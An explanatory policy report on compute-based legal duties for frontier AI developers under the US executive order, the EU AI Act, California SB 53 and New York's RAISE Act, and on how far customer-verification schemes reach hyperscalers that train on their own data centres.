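# AI developers' legal duties that apply whoever supplies the compute, and how far they cover hyperscalers

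## What is a developer-side duty, and why ask who owns the computers?

A developer-side duty is a legal duty that falls on the company that trains or releases an AI model, whoever owns the computers. The US federal government had a version in place from October 2023 to January 2025, and the European Union, California and New York have since enacted their own. Most of these duties require the company to tell somebody outside it that a very large model exists and how the company manages the model's risks.

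Ownership of the computers matters because lawmakers could also place legal duties on the company that supplies the computing. A cloud company can check who its customers are and notice when one of them starts an enormous computing job. But some of the largest AI developers own their data centres, so no outside supplier sees the work they do there.

### Training compute as a legal trigger

A large AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, which a company adjusts during training by running vast amounts of text, images or other data through the model. The arithmetic runs on specialised chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres that house tens of thousands of these chips close together so that they can work on a single job. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that job takes, measured in floating-point operations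 (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures the speed of hardware. The legal thresholds for models are set in total FLOP.

Legislators who want to reach only the most capable models need a test that companies can apply before training, when nobody yet knows exactly what a model will be able to do. Companies must budget for training compute, so they can usually make a good estimate of it in advance. Compute also tracks capability, though loosely. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) estimate that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, and they argue that more compute has typically meant more capability. A high compute threshold also spares small companies, since few can pay for such large training runs. The paper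 cites an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

Chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so a government can find them, count them and deny access to them much more easily than it can with data or ideas.

The measure has known faults. Better algorithms let a developer get the same result from fewer operations, so over time a fixed threshold misses more capable models. Egan and Heim also accept that their scheme would miss specialised models that need little compute, some of which have already raised concerns about biochemical weapons. They want governments to review the threshold regularly, and they use compute to identify companies worth questioning, not to measure danger itself.

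### Two places to attach a duty

A law that uses this trigger must also specify who has to act on it. It can name the developer or the compute provider, which is whoever supplies the computers for a training run. The provider is often a hyperscaler, a company such as Google, Microsoft or Amazon that owns very large data centres and rents out computing from them.

Proposals aimed at the compute provider borrow from banking. American banks must establish who their customers are and who ultimately owns them, monitor accounts over time and report suspicious activity to the government. This is usually called "know your customer" (KYC), or customer verification. Egan and Heim propose similar rules for cloud computing. The government would set a threshold in total operations. Cloud companies already charge by the chip-hour, so a provider can convert a customer's bill into an operation count without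 looking at the customer's code or data. Warnings would come at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider would have to complete the identity checks by the time a customer reaches the threshold, or cut off access. It would also report to the government any customer that fits an official high-risk profile. A later proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), keeps this design and suggests tying it to licences for large-scale computing.

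Heim and colleagues want providers to do more than check identities. A provider could use its own usage records to confirm that a developer had reported a run as the law required, and could withhold computing from a developer that had not. This check is the strongest reason to involve the provider. The paper points out that AI companies' reports about themselves may be unreliable because the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. A cloud company's records give the regulator a second account of the same run, from a business with somewhat different interests. It is unclear how different those interests are when the cloud company is also the developer's close commercial partner, as Microsoft was to OpenAI when Heim and colleagues wrote.

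California came close to enacting such a scheme. In August 2024 its lawmakers passed SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Most of the bill concerned developers, but one section placed duties on anyone who operated a "computing cluster". This meant a set of machines that could be used to train AI, were linked by a data-centre network of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. The bill mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. At its theoretical maximum, the smallest qualifying cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, but real clusters run below their maximum and would take longer.

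When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to:

- obtain the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the exercise before each later use on that scale
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, with dates and times
- hold records of all this for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request
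- be able to shut down promptly any resources that the customer was using to train or run models.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called these "know your customer" requirements. They clearly resemble banking rules and share one of their weaknesses, which is that companies may have little reason to comply. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties for over a decade, until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985 and reporting rose sharply. Under the bill, an operator would have faced a fine of at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, up to $10 million for a related series. A $50,000 fine seems unlikely to have worried a hyperscaler much. A developer whose violation caused serious harm would have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of its training compute, or $10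 million for a first offence on a $100 million run.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so the question never came up. SB 53, which California enacted a year later, puts its duties on developers and has no counterpart to the cluster-operator section.

### Three ways to supply a training run

Whether customer verification can work depends on how the developer gets its computing, and there are three common arrangements.

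In the first, a laboratory rents from a cloud company, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did from hyperscalers when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024. Here the scheme has what it needs: a contract between two companies, an invoice, and a supplier who knows how many chips the customer used and for how long. But the supplier cannot see everything. Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and some sell "confidential computing", which is designed to stop the supplier from looking at the data. From outside, it can be hard to tell training from heavy everyday use of a finished model. A laboratory's rented compute also doesn't all go into one model. Egan and Heim estimate that total use during development can be two to four times the compute of the final run, because developers experiment first. The supplier's count is therefore better evidence that someone should ask how much compute went into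 a model than it is of the amount itself.

In the second arrangement a hyperscaler trains a model in its own data centres, as Google does. Apply SB 1047's cluster section to that case and it has nothing to act on. In the text that the California Legislature passed, the operator's duties arise "when a customer utilizes compute resources" on the necessary scale. The bill's opening list of definitions covers fifteen terms, and "customer" is not one of them. A company that uses its own machines is not, in ordinary English, its own customer. It pays no invoice by credit card and has no identity to prove to itself. A lawyer might argue that an AI subsidiary which buys computing from a sister company is a customer, and that may be right, but then the company that checks and the company it checks belong to the same parent. (SB 1047's developer duties would still have applied to the hyperscaler. Only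 the outside check drops out.)

Advocates of customer verification saw this difficulty early. Egan and Heim thought it could be desirable for large technology companies to monitor and record their internal use too, but that this would probably require additional legal authority from the President. They left the details to further research. A few months later, Heim and colleagues argued more firmly that a major technology company should not be exempt because it labels its usage "internal provisions" or does not call itself a customer. They defined compute providers broadly enough to include companies, such as Meta, that build data centres mainly for their own use.

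A statute could adopt that definition, which would fix the wording problem, but there would still be no second account from another company. A hyperscaler presumably keeps detailed logs of its internal jobs, perhaps better ones than it keeps for customers, but the company under scrutiny would be the only one holding them.

Another option is to attach the duty to the cluster, since its owner can report on it even when there is no customer. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed a rule that would have collected reports on large computing clusters as well as on powerful models (*Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024). But an official who knows that a company owns a very large cluster still doesn't know what the company is training on it, and the government would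 again depend on the developer for that information.

In the third arrangement, a developer trains partly on its own hardware and partly on rented machines. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the main training run in its own data centre, then rents a cluster for another 4 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour. Under SB 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, the developer adds the two together, and the total of 1.2 × 10^26 puts the model over the 10^26 threshold. The cloud company sees only the fine-tuning, which is well under it. Splitting a job among several cloud companies has the same effect. Doing so deliberately resembles "structuring" in banking, where customers break up large cash deposits to stay below the reporting limit. Cloud companies could in principle share information to work out the total,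 which the developer already knows, but American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other.

Putting the duty on the developer has an advantage in all three arrangements, because the developer knows what the run is for, how much computing went into it from every source, and what the finished model can do. The drawback is that the regulator gets this information from the company with the most reason to slant it. Heim and colleagues offered their scheme as a complement to rules for developers, not a replacement, and on this reasoning they were right to do so. But a scheme that works for rented computing and fails for a hyperscaler's own would leave some of the best-resourced developers with the least outside scrutiny.

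### The four regimes

Four bodies of law have imposed duties on developers based on the compute used to train their models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial readiness, to require companies to report to the federal government on their largest training runs. The EU AI Act requires a model's provider, roughly the company that places it on the European market under its own name, to notify the European Commission once the model meets the compute threshold. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish information about their largest models and to report serious safety incidents to the state. As amended, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law, though Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes a few important differences.

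Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, gives the dates for the two stages of the European rules, under which companies owed the duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives California's dates, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives New York's. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* notes that California's threshold matches the one in the 2023 executive order. The European threshold is ten times lower.

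| Regime | Adopted | Training compute threshold | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reports under the Defense Production Act | Executive order of 30 October 2023 | More than 10^26 operations | Ended; President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | In force 1 August 2024 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Model duties apply since 2 August 2025, enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
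| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

None of these developer duties depends on there being a customer. The same wording covers a hyperscaler that trains a large enough model in its own data centers and a laboratory that rents every chip. SB 1047's cluster section could not have covered both. But customer verification was meant to provide both a company with a duty to report and an outsider able to notice if it didn't. When a company trains on its own computers, does a duty on the developer provide both, or only the first?

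## How does a company know that a training run has crossed a legal threshold?

Under all four regimes, the developer itself first estimates how many operations a model has used, or will use, and compares the total with the legal threshold. It can base the estimate on the model's design or on the hardware, and it then has to decide which operations count toward the total.

### Counting from the model

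A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token in the training data, the computers make a forward pass through the model to predict what comes next, then a backward pass to work out how each weight should change. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, put the forward pass at about two operations per parameter (another word for a weight) and the backward pass at about four. Hence the usual formula:

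training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly ten times the European threshold but 4% below the American one. If the developer then used another 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well it scored, the total would reach 1.06 × 10^26 and exceed the American threshold too.

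The formula uses the number of *active* parameters. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only part of the network. If the example model had 2 trillion parameters but used 400 billion for any one token, the correct figure would still be 400 billion. A developer that entered 2 trillion would overstate its compute fivefold.

The formula ignores most of the computation needed to relate each token to the others in a long text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25. They reasonably call this discrepancy small, but the same correction would put the example model over 10^26 before any reinforcement learning.

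Reinforcement learning can cause a much larger error, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and 10^11 to train on it. Applying the formula only to the training examples would have missed more than 99% of the computing.

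### Counting from the hardware

The other method starts with the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. They spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish, and Erben and colleagues give a normal utilisation range of 20% to 60% for language models.

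Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, so 100,000 of them have a peak of about 10^20. (xAI's cluster in Memphis reached that number of chips in July 2024.) At 40% utilisation, a cluster of this size performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so it reaches 10^25 operations in about 3 days and 10^26 in about 29 days. At 20% utilisation it would need about 58 days to reach 10^26, and at 60% about 19 days.

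A company can also use the wrong peak speed, since a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. The same chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A company that trained in 8-bit but looked up the 16-bit speed would report half the true figure.

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation. It is simple, it covers any training technique, and the developer can report the result without revealing the model's design or the size of its dataset. But it can't easily separate operations that count toward the threshold from those that don't when both run on the same chips. It also misses any work done on machines the developer doesn't control, for example when the developer pays to use another company's model to write training data.

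The two methods usually give similar results. Across 23 estimates for which developers had published enough detail, Erben and colleagues found an average difference of about 1.4 times. A difference of that size hardly matters for a model far above or below a threshold, but it matters a great deal for the example model, since 1.4 times 9.6 × 10^25 is 1.34 × 10^26. They would therefore require developers to report both figures and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product.

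However, agreement between the two methods can be weak evidence that the estimate is correct, because the methods are not always independent. Engineers often calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations each token should need, then dividing by the peak speed. If a developer puts that figure into the hardware formula, the peak speed cancels out and the result is the model-based estimate again. A regulator who wanted two separate estimates would have to ask how the developer calculated utilisation.

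The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a provider estimate training compute by any method if, in its best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%. They do not require dual reporting. The provider must document its assumptions and count every operation equally, whatever the number format. Under this margin, a provider could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that used 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold of 10^25.

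### What goes into the total

The four regimes differ on which operations to add together. President Biden's executive order, which set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, did not explain how to count them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule would have required a company to report any single training run of more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, the rule would not have covered the example model, because neither of its two training runs, of 9.6 × 10^25 and 10^25 operations, exceeded that threshold.

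SB 53 and New York's amended law close that gap by counting reinforcement learning and any other material modification toward the total, as well as fine-tuning. The example model therefore becomes a frontier model in both states partway through its reinforcement learning.

The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and the Commission's guidelines explain this in much more detail than either state's law. As a general rule, a provider counts all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after its main training run starts, even after release, as part of the same model's life, so the total never goes back to zero. A provider that released a model at 8 × 10^24 operations and used another 3 × 10^24 on updates would cross the European threshold after release.

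If a provider trains on synthetic data (data generated by an AI model) that isn't publicly accessible, it must count the computing used to generate that data, including any samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computing for all 100. Providers need not count the computing behind public synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

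A provider may also leave out:

- tests that don't improve the model, such as safety evaluations
- research that helps only through what the staff learn from it, including failed experiments
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the "reward models" that score answers during reinforcement learning
- the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller one learns to imitate, a technique called distillation.

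These exclusions can be large. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model takes two to four times as much compute in total as the final training run, and that total includes a lot of experimentation that would not count here.

| Computing spent on | Proposed US federal rule | California and New York | EU, under the Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts | Counts |
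| The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Separate run, read literally | Added | Added |
| Generating private synthetic data | Not specified | Not specified | Added, with discarded samples |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Not specified | Not specified | Left out |
| Failed experiments and safety tests | Not specified | Not specified | Left out |
| Example model: 9.6 × 10^25, then 10^25 | Under 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 |

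The guidelines also set a lower threshold, because the 10^25 presumption applies only to general-purpose models and the Commission needed a rough test for what those are. A model meets the test if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only do a narrow job doesn't qualify, whatever its size. The Commission's examples include systems that play chess, forecast the weather or transcribe speech. For this test, a provider counts only the computing that directly updates the model's weights, so "training compute" has two meanings in the same document.

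### Estimating before the run starts

Counting operations after the run may be too late. The AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. On the 10^20 cluster, a provider that waited until its logs recorded 10^25 operations would reach that point on the third day. If it then took the full two weeks to notify the Commission, the run would have performed nearly 6 × 10^25 operations by then.

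The European Commission expects providers to estimate the total training compute before they begin the main run. An estimate above 10^25 FLOP starts the two-week notification period immediately. A provider with a lower estimate must keep monitoring its compute use throughout the model's development. Erben and colleagues think developers would typically be certain enough that a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins, though they acknowledge inferring this from limited public information.

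California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer has used or intends to use, so a company can likewise owe duties from the first day of a run that will take a month to cross the threshold. SB 53 has no equivalent of the Commission's instructions for making the estimate, and it states no margin of error.

### Computing that another company paid for

Training compute is hardest to count when a developer starts from a model that someone else trained. Suppose one company uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and releases the weights, and a hyperscaler uses another 6 × 10^25 to train it further. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total. Is it over the American threshold?

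California's definition of a frontier model suggests that the modified model is one, since the count includes both the original training run and later modifications. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on the compute that the developer has used or intends to use, and neither company has used 10^26 operations. On that reading, the model is a frontier model but has no frontier developer. A court might instead treat the hyperscaler as having used the base model's compute when it used the base model. The statute doesn't settle the point. Counting the base model's compute would turn a start-up that slightly adjusts a very large open model into a frontier developer, while excluding it would let a well-resourced company start from a model that had already used most of the threshold amount, with none of that compute counting toward the company's total.

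The Commission's guidelines are clearer about what to count towards the total. A provider that builds on existing weights includes the computing that went into them. Separate rules decide when a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties. Erben and colleagues had proposed a more lenient way to count when a developer combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one mixture of experts. They recommended using only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because merging models adds much less capability than the total suggests. They admitted that this rule could let a developer hide computing by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's approach seems to give 10^26 FLOP for the same mixture.

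To count the compute used to train borrowed weights, the borrower also has to know how much there was, and developers seldom publish the figure. If they have disclosed the number of parameters and training tokens, the borrower can apply the formula. Otherwise, it has to guess. The Commission accepts approximations where precise information isn't available, provided the company explains them.

Distillation leaves a wider gap. Suppose the example model, with its 400 billion active parameters, generates 5 trillion tokens of private training data. Each token requires only a forward pass, so this takes about 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12), or 4 × 10^24 operations. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens that include this data takes another 3 × 10^24. The smaller model's European total is 7 × 10^24, which is under the threshold, although it was trained on the output of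 a model that took more than 10^26 operations to make. If the developer had generated ten times as much text and kept only the best tenth, the discarded samples would have raised the total to 4.3 × 10^25. Read literally, the exclusion for public data would also let a developer publish its synthetic data, train on it and count none of the computation that produced it.

Erben and colleagues would mostly have left synthetic data out of the total because other developers can reuse it and an auditor would struggle to trace it. But they acknowledged that a recital in the Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission's guidelines follow the recital but don't bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can say definitively what "cumulative" means.

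### Is compute worth counting?

Critics argue that compute is a poor guide to danger, and their oldest complaint is that training is becoming more efficient. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a mathematical reasoning test rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that used about 2% of its original training compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run, which improved its reasoning disproportionately. Distillation, as described above, transfers some of a large model's ability to a small one. And since OpenAI's o1, many models have worked through a problem at length before answering. This uses compute each time someone asks a question (at "inference"), which doesn't count towards the training total. The same weights can therefore become more capable in use without getting any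 closer to a threshold.

The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE, 2025), a Brussels think tank, objects to compute thresholds on more legal grounds. The drafters of the AI Act began with a technology-neutral definition of AI systems, and CERRE regards the "unidimensional" compute thresholds they added for general-purpose models as a significant departure from it. Thresholds can also distort research. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of cumulative compute gives developers a reason to choose designs that score low on it.

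The main defence of compute thresholds is still that a regulator can apply them before there is a model to test. Outsiders can also check compute, at least in principle. Erben and colleagues, like Egan and Heim, would use it only to decide which models to examine. They want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they think the other available measures do this less well. They also argue that later improvements still depend on a large initial training run, and that companies have tended to use efficiency gains to train bigger models rather than to save money. If so, a hyperscaler's largest models will keep crossing the thresholds, and the concern is the smaller models it derives from them.

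A compute threshold is much easier to defend as a first filter under EU law than under California's or New York's, because a first filter depends on the checks that follow it. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. California and New York have no similar way to designate a model below 10^26 operations, so their frontier-model duties don't apply to it, however capable it is.

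Even people who accept the method disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, and the regulator's limited staff is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP because they expected 10^25 to cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which was too wide a range for planning how many inspectors to hire.

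The choice depends on whether the threshold is meant to mark a fixed level of ability or the current frontier. The Act suggests the frontier, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission accepts that this level will change. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest runs would have grown 64 to 125 times from the end of 2023 to the end of 2026, and a threshold that kept pace would now be closer to 10^27 than to 10^25.

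The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. France and Germany wanted it higher to spare their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter at the regulatory news service MLex, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). In July the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the compute threshold, which remains at 10^25 FLOP. Raising it to 10^26 would probably make little difference to a hyperscaler's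 largest models, but the duties it triggers would no longer apply to mid-sized ones unless the Commission designated them individually.

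## What must a developer tell the European Commission, and when?

A provider whose model crosses the European threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The notice can be brief, but the model's classification also requires the provider to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

### How a model gets its classification

The European Commission's online edition of the AI Act includes all amendments up to 27 July 2026. Under its *Article 51*, a general-purpose model becomes one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", measured with suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise.

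The presumption applies without a decision by the Commission. A provider that never notifies the Commission therefore still has every duty that comes with the classification, and has also broken the notification rule.

The duty to notify covers any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. A provider whose model matched the most advanced ones after only 8 × 10^24 operations would therefore legally have to notify too. This would be hard to enforce. A provider can calculate its training compute, but Article 51 sets no benchmark score at which capabilities become "high impact". The Commission can add benchmarks by delegated act.

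### When the two weeks start

Under *Article 52*, a provider has to send its notice promptly and can take no more than two weeks. The two weeks start when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met", in practice whichever comes first.

*Recital 112*, on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's site, explains the earlier starting point. Training a general-purpose model takes a lot of planning, and companies allocate the computing in advance, so they can know that a model will cross the threshold before they finish training it.

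Suppose that on 1 March a company assigns a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips to a single training run, which will start on 1 April and last 29 days. Anyone who has seen the schedule can work out that, at normal utilisation, the run will take about 10^26 operations. The company should therefore notify the Commission by 15 March, more than two weeks before training starts. If the duty arose only once the run had passed 10^25 operations, which would happen on 3 April, the company could wait until 17 April.

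The wording doesn't specify who in the company has to know. An engineer may see that a run will cross the threshold months before a lawyer hears about it. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should make an estimate before the main run begins, so the company should know by then at the latest, but an approved chip allocation could show that it knew earlier.

A hyperscaler that uses its own chips owes the same notice by the same date as a laboratory that rents them, but a late notice would be harder to prove. The laboratory will usually have a dated contract with another company. The hyperscaler needs no such contract to assign chips to its own researchers, so the evidence of when it knew may exist only in its internal planning records.

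The recital also explains what the Commission gains from early notice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can anticipate which models will reach the market, and the provider can start discussing them with it. Early notice matters most when the provider plans to publish the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies once other people have downloaded them. (Whether any of this applies to a model that the company never intends to release is a separate question.)

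### What the notice contains

Article 52 requires a developer to provide "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". For a model that crosses the compute threshold, this presumably means the operation count and enough explanation to support it. A company that notifies before training can only estimate the count. The article does not require the developer to say where the data centre is, who owns the chips, what the model is for or how it performed in safety tests.

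The provider must also keep much more information than this in technical documentation, which it gives to the AI Office or national authorities only on request. Under *Article 53*, the documentation for a general-purpose model must cover how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

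Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights and certain other information, are exempt from the duties to keep technical documentation and to inform companies that build on the model. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a hyperscaler that openly releases its largest models must still meet both duties.

### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

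With its notice, a provider may submit arguments that the model does not present systemic risks despite meeting the condition. Article 52 allows this only "exceptionally", and the reason must lie in the model's "specific characteristics". The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that it finds insufficiently substantiated, in which case the model keeps its classification.

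The guidelines require a provider to base this case on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. For example, a company might show that it used 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train a model that still performs far below the leading ones, perhaps because the training went badly. Arguing that the company has excellent safeguards would probably fail, because the classification exists to require them.

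A provider that notifies the Commission before training has no finished model to test, but under Article 52 it should submit its arguments with the notice. It could extrapolate from smaller models, but that is weak evidence for an exceptional case. Waiting for test results would make the notice late. The article leaves unclear whether a provider can notify on time and send the results afterwards. It also sets no deadline for the Commission's reply and does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime, so a cautious company would comply while it waited.

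This argument seems very unlikely to succeed for a hyperscaler's best model. It looks more promising for mid-sized models, and it should get easier to make over time because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, and a model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP falls further behind them each year. If the Commission keeps the current threshold, it may have to consider a growing number of "exceptional" cases.

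### Models that nobody notified

If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risks that the provider has not notified it about, it may designate the model as one with systemic risks. It may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it.

The Commission must base such a designation on criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, the compute used to train it and its number of business users in the EU. In its FAQ, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or ability to use tools can be decisive. These criteria matter for the small models that a hyperscaler derives from its largest ones, because the Commission can still designate a model for its capabilities or number of business users when distillation keeps its training compute below 10^25 FLOP.

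A provider with objective, detailed and new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 offers this procedure for designated models but does not mention models whose providers argued against the compute presumption and lost.

All of this depends on the Commission finding out about a model, and one still in training in a company's own data centre is harder to notice than a chatbot with millions of European users. The panel has had little time to help. Its 60 experts had only recently held their first meeting when enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

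The same announcement describes a confidential tool that lets people who work with model providers report possible violations, and a separate channel for companies that build on the models. When a hyperscaler trains a model internally, no outside cloud supplier sees the job, and an employee may be the closest substitute.

### The public list

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article gives no date for the first version.

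The Commission does not appear to have published this list as of 6 December 2026. Its August announcement links to the guidelines, the Code of Practice and a template for training-content summaries, but not to a list of models. The Commission did publish a list with the announcement, but it names more than 180 organisations that signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

Without the official list, outsiders can estimate which models exceed 10^25 FLOP but usually can't tell whether the provider has notified the Commission. They also can't see whether the Commission has accepted a provider's argument that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. This lack of information matters more for a hyperscaler's own runs than for rented ones, because a cloud supplier that knew the size of a customer's run could at least compare it with a public list.

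### The duties that follow

Systemic-risk classification adds four duties to the ones that all general-purpose providers owe. Under *Article 55*, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, the provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that come from developing the model as well as from releasing or using it
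- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities without undue delay
- maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

These risks include cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, according to the Commission's August announcement. The Commission has issued a template for reporting serious incidents, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

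The provider carries out the evaluations or arranges for someone else to do so. Article 55 does not require it to get the Commission's approval before releasing the model, or to submit the evaluation results routinely. The Commission can request them, but a provider that does only what the Act requires will otherwise send little beyond its initial notice and its incident reports.

### What the Code of Practice adds

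Article 55 uses general words such as "adequate" and "state of the art", so a company may not know how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, gives more detail. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, shortly before its guidelines (Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, 2025). The chapters on transparency and copyright concern all general-purpose providers, and the Safety and Security chapter only those whose models have systemic risk.

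A company that signs the safety chapter first writes a framework, its standing policy for identifying, measuring and limiting systemic risks. The framework must state what level of risk the company would accept, and the company gives the AI Office a copy. During development, the company runs lighter tests at points chosen beforehand, for example after a certain amount of training compute. It then prepares a report on the risk assessment and safeguards for that model, and normally sends this to the AI Office by the time it releases the model.

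The chapter also sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to make an initial report of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model's weights), ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. In its answers to common questions, the Commission also points to the chapter's measures on a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

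The Code therefore changes what the Commission hears, and when.

| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the condition | Commission | Within two weeks of meeting it, or of knowing that it will |
| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities | On request |
| Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; signatories have 2 to 15 days |
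| Safety framework, signatories only | AI Office | After the company adopts or updates it |
| Model report, signatories only | AI Office | Normally by release |
| Summary of training content | The public | When the model reaches the market |

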